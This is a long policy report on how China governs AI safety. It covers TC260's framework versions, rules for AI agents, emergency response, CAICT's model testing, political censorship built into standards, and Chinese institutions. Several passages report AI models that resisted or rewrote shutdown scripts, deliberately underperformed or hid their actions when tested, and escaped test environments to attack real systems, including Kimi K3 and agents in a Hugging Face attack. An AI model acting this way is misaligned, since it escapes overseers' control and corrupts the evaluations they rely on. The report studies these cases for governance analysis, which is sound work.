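Foreign companies can take part in some of this work. China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, promises foreign-invested companies an equal role in setting standards, and TC260 had already admitted Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft in 2016. The law's promise does not cover foreign universities or foundations, or guarantee any company a seat in WG9, TC260's AI safety working group. Foreign experts whose organizations have no Chinese subsidiary can comment on published drafts or help a Chinese member of the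 drafting group with a technical problem.

The drafters of the Framework give some idea of whom TC260 turns to. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies that work for the CAC, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, along with unnamed research institutes and companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion column, puts the number of institutes, universities and companies at 26. The Framework closes with acknowledgements, which are a sensible place to start looking for a contact.

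### Three versions of the Framework

TC260 has published a new version of the Framework every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats version 2.0 as a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, and finds that it shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

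The comparison below draws on TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). For version 2.0, it relies on Zhang and colleagues, Sheehan and Singer, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

| Risk | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
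|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future danger: AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | A similar danger, with "preventing loss of control" as a new governing principle | Also a present problem, with examples of models that deceived testers or resisted shutdown |
| Misuse for weapons | Help for non-experts with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles; automated cyber weapons | Weapons proliferation, with more attention to open-source models | A separate category on cyberattacks, including autonomous cyber weapons that attackers direct in plain language |
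| Self-improving AI | Not among the listed risks | A sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence | Models already show signs of improving themselves |

The documents' classification of loss of control has changed as much as their wording. Version 1.0 put it last in a list of ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order. Version 3.0 still counts escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society. But it also lists the behaviour that could lead there as a defect of the model itself, alongside invented facts, and engineers are more likely to test for a defect than for an ethical concern about the future.

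Version 3.0 supports this with cases from industry reports. Some models disabled or rewrote the script meant to shut them down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Still others broke out of their test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 does not name the companies, but the last description matches the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 by agents that had escaped from OpenAI. If TC260 meant that attack, it added an incident involving an American company's agents to a Chinese standards document within about two months.

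The passage on self-improvement is more cautious. The preface describes a self-accelerating trend in which models optimise themselves, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what people can foresee and control. It calls for attention and vigilance. The preface isn't binding on laboratories, but Chinese researchers can now cite an official text when they raise self-improvement with officials.

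Version 1.0 already recommended that developers keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, and that they be able to trace the end use of their systems to prevent weapons manufacture. Version 3.0 covers cyberattacks in more detail, after a year in which models became much better at them. It warns that AI lets unskilled attackers run complex operations, that older defences based on fixed rules may fail, and that an agent with a legitimate task may attack another system without being told to. The OhmyNews columnist finds that the full text covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, along with a much longer list of social and political ones.

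TC260 is equally critical of open models and of closed ones, the American alternative. It notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also notes that outsiders can hardly check a closed model's safeguards, because one company has designed them on its own. The criticism of open models is notable because TC260 is under the CAC, and China's leading developers mostly favour open-weight models.

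None of the Framework's three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies. The Framework's contents can become binding later. In January 2025, for example, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to put the first version into practice. A risk in the Framework therefore has a better chance of appearing in a test, though this may take years and some risks may never be included.

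### Rules for AI agents

Standards for agents have moved faster than those for other advanced risks. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes autonomously and keep the final say.

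A duty to "improve" an ability has no obvious pass mark. Version 3.0 of the Framework adds detail in an appendix on agents, whose requirements the OhmyNews column compares to the way an employer manages staff. Each agent must have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and a person must approve high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it must withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any remaining processes. China has also published a guidance document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026.

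China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told the outlet it would be the world's first. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack real production systems.

The drafters will have to decide what counts as loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security research centre, CISS, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It distinguishes between a system no longer following set rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. The first can happen without the second, as when an agent deletes the wrong files but its user can still switch it off. A test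 for the first would measure errors, while a test for the second would have to check whether the agent resists correction.

Foreign specialists can probably contribute more to this standard than to any other Chinese AI standard, because American and British laboratories have documented many of the failures its drafters want to prevent.

### Emergency response

The party-state has started to fit AI into its existing system for responding to disasters and industrial accidents. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo that China should build systems for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. By then, TC260 had published draft emergency-response guidelines for companies that offer generative AI, and it issued the final text on 22 September 2025.

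The guidelines follow the stages of China's general emergency law. A company prepares by setting up a response team, writing procedures and holding drills. It monitors the inputs and outputs of its models in real time. When something goes wrong, it classifies and contains the incident, suspending the service if necessary, and reports significant cases to the regulator. Afterwards it reviews what happened and updates its plans. The guidelines define four levels of severity, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Widespread AI-generated misinformation that threatened national security would be at the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data at the second highest.

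Accounts of their scope differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories of incident, which TC260 took from an older cybersecurity standard. AI Safety in China groups them into content security, data security and cyberattacks. It finds only brief references to attacks carried out with AI, and no mention of loss of control or of other dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The omission of loss of control is striking because one week earlier TC260 had released version 2.0 of the Framework, which added a principle on preventing it.

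According to the newsletter, the procedures could later be used for more extreme risks. That is plausible for reporting channels and response teams, which a company would need in any emergency. But suspending a public chatbot would do little against an agent that had copied itself to another company's servers, and even less against misuse of an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

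### What CAICT has tested

CAICT, MIIT's testing body, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. It works with an industry alliance to attract companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies could register for the 2026 round in June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise results. The tests include the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and development platforms, and how autonomously AI systems write code.

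The most informative results so far come from July 2025, when CAICT examined 15 Chinese coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek.

| Risk rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

CAICT tested, among other things, how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. This is close to the tests that foreign safety institutes run, and CAICT rated most of the models medium or high risk. But it did not name the models in most of its published results. A bank choosing a coding assistant could not tell from such results which products to avoid, and the developers of the worst models faced little public pressure to fix them.

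Other findings are hard to interpret without more data. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it. That tripling could be a rise from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

Companies also choose whether to take the tests, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. Buyers learn nothing from the certificates about firms that never applied. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the scholars' drafts of an AI law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. She said the system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that existing rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, and they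 want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks.

Outsiders can test some Chinese models without an invitation. In August 2026, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed the environment in which they were testing it. Chinese standards also allow developers to hire third-party assessors and provide for audits of open models by outside bodies and security researchers. A foreign laboratory could send its results to the developer before publishing them, which would probably improve the next version more than a general appeal for more testing would.

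### Political censorship in the same standards

The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) objects that these standards treat political obedience as a form of safety. Its digital rights report (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 study by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Under these standards, content that departs from the Party's account of events counts as a content security risk, and developers must restrict or remove it.

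TC260's own English translation of version 1.0 of the Framework lists threats to "ideological security" under "information and content safety". Both "security" and "safety" translate the Chinese word *anquan*. Version 3.0 again covers illegal information that endangers ideological security, according to OhmyNews, and its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty. The Framework also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

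HRIC asked Kimi K3 a handful of questions. The model would not evaluate Xi or the Communist Party, or explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, and suggested changing the subject. When asked to evaluate Donald Trump, it answered in detail. This was a small test of one model, but the pattern is what one would expect from the standards.

Training data, as well as censorship rules, may cause such refusals by carrying some of a country's censorship into models that its government has never regulated. HRIC also reports a study by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some from outside China. When asked to write political criticism, the models declined 34 percent of the time if the request concerned a country that restricts speech, but only 14 percent of the time if it concerned a freer one.

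Kimi K3 also shows that political control of a model's answers does not ensure control of its behaviour. The model avoided questions about 1989, yet it got around a British test environment. A regulator that judged it mainly by its answers to sensitive questions would have learnt little about its ability to get around such an environment.

Tests of whether a model writes working attack code, resists shutdown or helps a novice make a pathogen are easy to separate from censorship, because the results do not depend on anyone's view of the Party. CAICT's coding evaluation shows that a Chinese institute can test for such dangers without also testing for political content. Other work at CAICT is harder to separate from censorship. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, found that 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and they called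 this a new type of content security risk. A method for monitoring a model's reasoning could detect both a plan to deceive its testers and a forbidden view that the model considered before giving an approved answer.

Sharing safeguards is more likely to strengthen censorship than sharing tests. A technique that stops users from tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent will usually also stop them from tricking it into discussing the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Training-data filters and conversation monitoring can also be used for censorship, since the operator chooses what they look for. Outside experts who want to avoid this can focus on tests of dangerous abilities and on control of AI agents, and be more careful about sharing methods that make refusals harder to bypass. They can also ask CAICT to report each type of risk separately, so that a good score on political content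 does not obscure a bad one on cyberattacks.

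## What Chinese leaders, scientists and the public say about AI risk

TC260, a technical committee, has warned about loss of control. Senior leaders, ministers, scientists and the state press also talk about AI risk, but they disagree about which dangers matter most and how near they are. Some scientists write about threats to human survival, while a security minister worries first about political rumours. According to CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable.

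### Xi Jinping and the senior leadership

Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026, as AI Safety in China noted. According to The Straits Times, he said that the authorities should pay close attention to both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, and that AI should "always remain under human control". The terms "intrinsic" and "derivative" resemble TC260's distinction between defects in a model and AI's wider effects on society, so the speechwriters may have drawn on the committee's work. "Human control" could mean that an agent lets people switch it off, or that a chatbot never departs from what its operators permit.

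Xi usually mentions risk together with national ambition. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, summarised Xi's views in a September 2026 article, which David Cowhig (2026) translated on his blog. Chen quotes Xi as saying that China must improve AI regulation and "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing the technology. In Chen's summary, innovation is the main driving force and security is the baseline requirement. Developers must meet that baseline, but it does not require them to slow down once they have.

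Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology, made a similar point at Davos in January 2025. He compared AI to driving on a highway, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He was describing safety as something that makes speed possible, which is different from asking China to slow down for the sake of safety. AI Safety in China reports that he also called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and promised that China would not compete recklessly.

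The central government has been more specific about chemical weapons. In November 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that described the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, this appeared to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that risk. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention dangers from AI. The newsletter suggests that officials may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

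### The internet regulator and the security minister

The CAC has published more explicit warnings. After TC260 added its principle on preventing loss of control in 2025, the CAC's website published an expert's explanation that the principle was a safeguard against threats to human survival and development. The expert mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose", according to The Straits Times. The expert's interpretation is not binding, but the CAC chose to publish it. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Four months earlier, articles in state media had argued against a comprehensive law.

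Chen Yixin has different priorities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) summarises the six major risks he lists in an article in the CAC's own journal. Chen begins with threats to political, institutional and ideological security, writing that "hostile forces" use generative AI to invent political rumours and spread harmful information cheaply and in large quantities. The other five are cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and alleged monopolies, algorithmic decisions in "social governance", and AI's effect on military operations. The summary does not list AI escaping human control as a separate risk.

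Of Chen's warnings, the one about cyberattacks is closest to concerns raised abroad. He cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He argues that some countries and organisations can now find software vulnerabilities in bulk and automatically link them into complete attacks. He does not claim that anyone has used either model against China or discuss China's own offensive operations. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months.

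Any minister of state security would probably put political security first, since protecting Party rule is his ministry's job. The order of Chen's list is therefore weak evidence about the priorities of engineers at CAICT, or even of the CAC. The CAC released version 3.0 of the Framework a day later, with loss of control among its core risks.

### Scientists who warn of catastrophe

Some Chinese scientists go much further than the ministers. In November 2025, a committee of the CAC's World Internet Conference published a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with contributions from about 40 experts. They wrote that AI endangers strategic stability, international security "and even human survival". They warned that the danger of losing control of AI grows as it approaches superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond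 those of people. They proposed joint limits on AI in sensitive work related to weapons of mass destruction, shared early warning, and emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment.

The report had an obvious way to reach the regulator, but the newsletter AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. It concluded that experts, not yet the top leadership, were driving the discussion of extreme risks at the conference.

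Other scholars focus on specific dangers. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warns that models with their safeguards removed could help terrorists obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological materials. In May 2026, AI Safety in China covered an article by Chinese experts who argued that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. They cited the International AI Safety Report and the example of Mythos, and said that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead an effective response. Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend high-risk systems is based on similar fears.

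Company founders have also begun to speak publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Tsinghua CISS cites both as evidence of an emerging consensus in China that resembles Western developers' concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Two founders are too few to establish a consensus. The Straits Times' *Chinese newspaper People's Daily warns against 'Iron Curtain' in world AI* reports that Tang also argues frontier AI should remain broadly accessible rather than controlled by a few, which many people worried about misuse would dispute.

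Chinese scholars can publish warnings about catastrophe, but it is less certain that officials act on them. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that many academic discussions of AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policy.

### Why CAICT ranked loss of control lower

CAICT's 58-page report of November 2025 is the clearest case for treating loss of control as a distant problem. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and how developed the technology behind them already is. Its four authors came from CAICT, an AI industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI. The ranking is therefore more than a private opinion, though it is not government policy.

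| Priority | How CAICT assessed the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious consequences, high likelihood, already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low severity, high likelihood, high maturity | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, low maturity | Self-awareness and loss of control associated with AGI |
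| Low | Early-stage or limited in reach | Possibly applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

The paper accepted that loss of control would be extremely severe and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI advances. Its evidence on cyberattacks was much stronger, because CAICT had found that people without expertise could get working attack code from coding models in 32.7 percent of attempts.

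This method lets low near-term likelihood offset extreme severity, even though people have to prepare for an irreversible disaster before it looks likely. Since the Hugging Face attack, TC260 has listed escapes from test environments as a defect of existing models. By CAICT's criteria, that behaviour has become both more likely and more mature. CAICT could still rank a permanent loss of control lower, because an agent that breaks out of a test is far from a system that nobody can stop.

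The report is less convincing when it illustrates AI developing self-awareness with agents that conversed in a non-human language, because machines do not need to be aware of anything to exchange signals that people cannot read. It also leaves out the risk of AI helping people with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously called important.

CAICT's testing had narrowed as well. ChinAI notes that the April 2024 version of its safety benchmark covered an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", while the update for early 2025 reported only hallucination rates, or how often models invent facts. CAICT had either lost interest in the more speculative tests or found hallucination easier to measure and publish.

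### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that people in China are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos polls online and cautions that its respondents in China are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

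The question was about products and services, and someone who finds a translation app useful may still fear a system that people cannot switch off. The survey also predates the escapes and cyberattacks of 2026. Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a technology that the leadership promotes, though it is hard to estimate how many. The result is therefore good evidence that many urban Chinese welcome AI in daily life, but it doesn't reliably measure their views on loss of control.

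Expert opinion is even harder to express as a percentage. The scientists who sign warnings have chosen to speak about risk, and state newspapers choose the researchers they quote, so neither group is representative of Chinese AI researchers.

Scientific bodies also think they should guide public opinion. In April 2026, 16 societies under the China Association for Science and Technology jointly issued an initiative calling security the baseline for research, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. The societies wanted scientists to help the public understand AI's present stage and potential risks "accurately". That could mean explaining real dangers or calming fears that officials consider exaggerated.

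### How Beijing answered Dario Amodei

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported him. Several parts of China's party-state responded quickly to the essay.

Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei also wrote in the essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese laboratories from "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the American models' output. He also acknowledged that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China.

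Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering", confrontation and vicious competition serve no one's interest, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports. An English reader could easily think he was dismissing fears about AI itself.

The Chinese reports give a different impression. The state broadcaster CCTV quotes Guo as criticising those who spread "threat narratives" (*weixie xushi*, 威胁叙事). In CCTV's account, he was answering a question about American companies that called China's AI development a threat to the United States. Xinhua's Russian service translated the phrase literally, as "narratives about threats". But in Xinhua's Chinese report, the reporter's question begins with the call to slow down, and the headline contains the phrase "AI threat narrative", which could refer to AI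 in general or to China's AI. Guo was probably objecting mainly to the portrayal of China as a threat, though the wording also let him avoid saying whether AI development should slow down.

Much of Guo's answer in September was standard language. In July another spokesman, Lin Jian, had also said that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and should be open, inclusive and used for good, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development* (2026). Lin added that all parties should uphold the "security baseline", a phrase that does not appear in reports of Guo's answer.

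Global Times, a combative state newspaper, was much harsher. In *Targeting China's AI*, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" disguised as a rational statement about safety, and accused Amodei of wanting to choke off China's technology first and negotiate afterwards. But it also described "technological runaway" as a challenge for all of humanity, and argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

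The newspaper also interviewed three researchers, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises their views. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile, and said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that a company which describes AI as decisive for national security turns itself into "strategic infrastructure". All three arguments concern Amodei's motives and position, and could be right even if his warning about AI was correct.

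China Daily, a state newspaper aimed at foreign readers, called the companies' support for a slowdown a coordinated attempt to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It mocked the plan by comparing it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it ended by asking China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, and mentioned their planned AI safety dialogue as an opportunity.

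Sources disagree about the commerce ministry's role. Stan reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof of American "technological hegemony". An Associated Press report carried by Business Standard instead links the ministry's criticism to distillation accusations that American security agencies had made a few days earlier. The second account is more plausible, because a trade ministry has much more reason to answer another government's accusation than an executive's essay.

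Amodei's call for export controls gave Chinese officials and newspapers an easy reason to avoid discussing whether to slow AI development. Their reaction to his essay doesn't show how they would have responded to a proposal without export controls. Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). If the Chinese government expected Washington to race ahead, it might have refused a friendlier proposal too.

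Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report contained warnings at least as grave as Amodei's, had a foreign co-leader, and appeared at a CAC conference. It asked for wider international participation and contained no plan to preserve an American lead. It also reached a much smaller audience and did not ask China to give up anything immediately, so tone was only one of several differences. The lesson for outside organisations is that Chinese readers will probably judge their safety proposals together with their recommendations on chips, model theft and American leadership. Publishing the two separately may help, but readers who already know an organisation's views on export controls will remember them.

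### How to weigh a Chinese statement

A binding rule is the best evidence of what the party-state will require. A ministry spokesman's answer is official but often consists of stock phrases, so changes from the previous answer deserve the most attention. A signed article by a minister carries his authority within his own field, but it also follows conventions, such as Chen's long opening summary of Xi's statements, that reveal little about the minister's personal priorities.

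State newspapers help show which arguments the Party considers acceptable, but they do not make policy. It can also be unclear whether an article states the newspaper's own position. The Straits Times and Business Standard call the main Global Times piece an editorial, which would mean that it does, while Stan calls it a commentary.

Translations need similar care. Cowhig's unofficial translation of Chen's article is more useful than a news summary for following the argument. But it uses "security" for the baseline requirement and "safe" for the kind of AI that China should promote, and both words probably translate *anquan*. Anyone quoting either passage as evidence about AI safety should check the Chinese text.

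Familiar slogans can also be misread. AI Safety in China interpreted the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" in a 2025 essay as suggesting concern about loss of control. That may be right, but "controllable" in Chinese technology policy has also long meant not dependent on foreign suppliers. A statement that names a specific AI behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving testers, is much stronger evidence of that concern.

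### What officials mean by safety

Researchers disagree about whether China's official concern for AI *anquan* is mainly about dangerous AI or about protecting the Party and gaining diplomatic advantage. Sheehan and Singer read the Framework as supporting the first view. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* also says China has become more attentive to AI risk as frontier models have advanced.

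Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, warned in 2025 against mistaking shared vocabulary for shared aims. He was responding partly to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do. Colville examined sample questions written partly by a key body in the drafting of China's chatbot standard. In them, human rights advocacy counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity".

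Colville also found that 10 of the 17 Chinese companies that had signed safety commitments in December 2024 had contributed to the standard. Singer had read those commitments as evidence of a surprising consensus with foreign developers. The overlap shows that some signatories help to enforce censorship, but not that they regard catastrophic risk as a pretext.

The diplomatic motive is evident. Chen counts American technology controls as an AI risk, and the 16 scientific societies paired their call for security with opposition to "technological hegemony". Before Xi's speech in July, the *People's Daily* warned of an "AI Iron Curtain", although Reuters had reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. In November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join the Shanghai-based AI organisation China had founded,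 according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

ChinaFile reports that critics expect Beijing to use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls. They have some grounds, since the 2024 Geneva talks made no meaningful progress and China sent a delegation led by foreign ministry officials instead of technical experts.

TC260 tells Chinese engineers about models that deceive their testers, and regulators have begun drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents. Diplomacy does not explain this work, most of which is for a domestic audience and adds to Chinese companies' costs. The concern therefore seems sincere among technical experts and at least part of the CAC, and it has grown since 2024. The evidence does not support Clark's broader claim, because the rules the CAC enforces still focus much more on political content than on loss of control. Stronger evidence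 of a change would be a regulator delaying a commercially important Chinese model because it resisted shutdown, even though it had passed every political test.

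## Chinese think tanks and safety organisations

Most of the Chinese experts who warn about loss of control work at universities or state-backed laboratories, and a few belong to small organisations such as Concordia AI. These experts read foreign research, advise officials and receive visitors, so they are probably the best channel for foreign ideas about AI safety to reach a ministry.

### Universities and state laboratories

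China has spread AI safety work across many institutions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which institutions in Shanghai build the tools for testing advanced models and those in Beijing work out which risks the tests should cover.

| Organisation | Status | Main work on AI safety | Known access to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
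| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory with commercial activities | Model testing and technical research | Its director chairs WG9, TC260's AI safety working group |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Part of Tsinghua, a state university | Evaluation standards and ways for countries to cooperate | Xue Lan advises the State Council |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research institute led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Tests and studies of catastrophic risk | Zeng co-led a report for a CAC conference |
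| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed laboratory | Mostly builds models; brings Beijing's researchers together | Belongs to CnAISDA |
| Fudan University's AI governance centre | Part of a state university | Commentary on international governance | Little public evidence |
| Legal scholars | Staff of state universities and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Unofficial drafts of an AI law | Officials consult some of them on regulations |

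Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the strongest technically. It trains its own large models, so its researchers know how to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* credits the laboratory with about one in ten of the Chinese papers in Concordia's database of frontier safety research.

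The laboratory also has a conflict of interest, because it develops its own models and could be asked to judge its competitors' models. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

Tsinghua's access to government depends heavily on individuals. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call Xue Lan an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue could therefore take a foreign proposal for common safety tests from a Tsinghua seminar to the State Council, if he thought it worth raising. The university's College of AI opened a separate safety research hub in July 2026.

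Zeng Yi's institute goes furthest in studying extreme risks. Its ForesightSafety Bench project covers autonomous agents, robots, AI used in science, and threats to human survival. BAAI has a broader purpose. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a hub for technical AI development in Beijing. A visitor may find it more useful for meeting researchers than for its own safety work.

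Fudan's centre follows foreign debates closely. In February 2026 two of its research assistants published *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a commentary on a report by more than 100 experts that had come out that month. The commentary does not show which officials read the centre's work.

### How advice reaches officials

Internal reports are the least visible channel of influence. Chinese universities, academies and news organisations run bulletins called *neican* (内参, "internal reference"), which only officials receive. A scholar writes a short memo that sets out a problem and proposes a remedy. Editors at the scholar's institution decide whether to submit it, and a leader's staff decide whether the leader sees it. A leader who sees the memo can respond with a written comment, called a *pishi*.

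Many universities reward a *pishi*, a leader's written comment on a policy memo, much as they reward a journal article, so professors have a career reason to write memos. The author needs to work for an institution that can submit memos to officials, and usually has to keep the text private. A foreign expert can supply evidence for a memo but will rarely learn whether anyone used it.

A committee seat offers steadier influence, but to get one an expert needs both technical standing and an employer that officials trust. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, for example, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs WG9. His vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates information security.

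At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. Four days later TC260 listed agent safety among its priorities for the year. Officials had probably settled that list before Zhou spoke, but as chair he can influence how the group acts on it.

Foreign ideas about AI risk had reached China's AI policy advisers well before ChatGPT. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two members of a committee that advised on national AI strategy, worked with colleagues to publish an article on the risks of AGI. They drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and other Western work on keeping AI's goals in line with human ones.

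Ministries also commission studies. This guarantees the researcher an interested reader, but the ministry chooses the question and may keep the findings private. Researchers usually need an existing relationship with the officials concerned to get a commission, which favours established institutes.

Public reports need less permission, and foreigners can read them too, but nobody in government has to respond. Forums need a venue, official tolerance and speakers officials want to hear. Concordia AI has held its own safety forum at WAIC since at least 2025, according to its *Special Edition*. The 2026 forum brought Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan together with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations.

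An independent campaign group in China could publish reports and perhaps hold events, but it would have no institutional channel for memos and little chance of a committee seat. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast in which Nathan Labenz describes a two-week visit in July 2026, gives further reasons why China has no close equivalent of American safety groups. Chinese non-profits need government approval, mostly provide services for recognised social problems, and have no room for political activism. Their donors are also conventional, whereas American safety groups could start with one wealthy patron and an unpopular idea.

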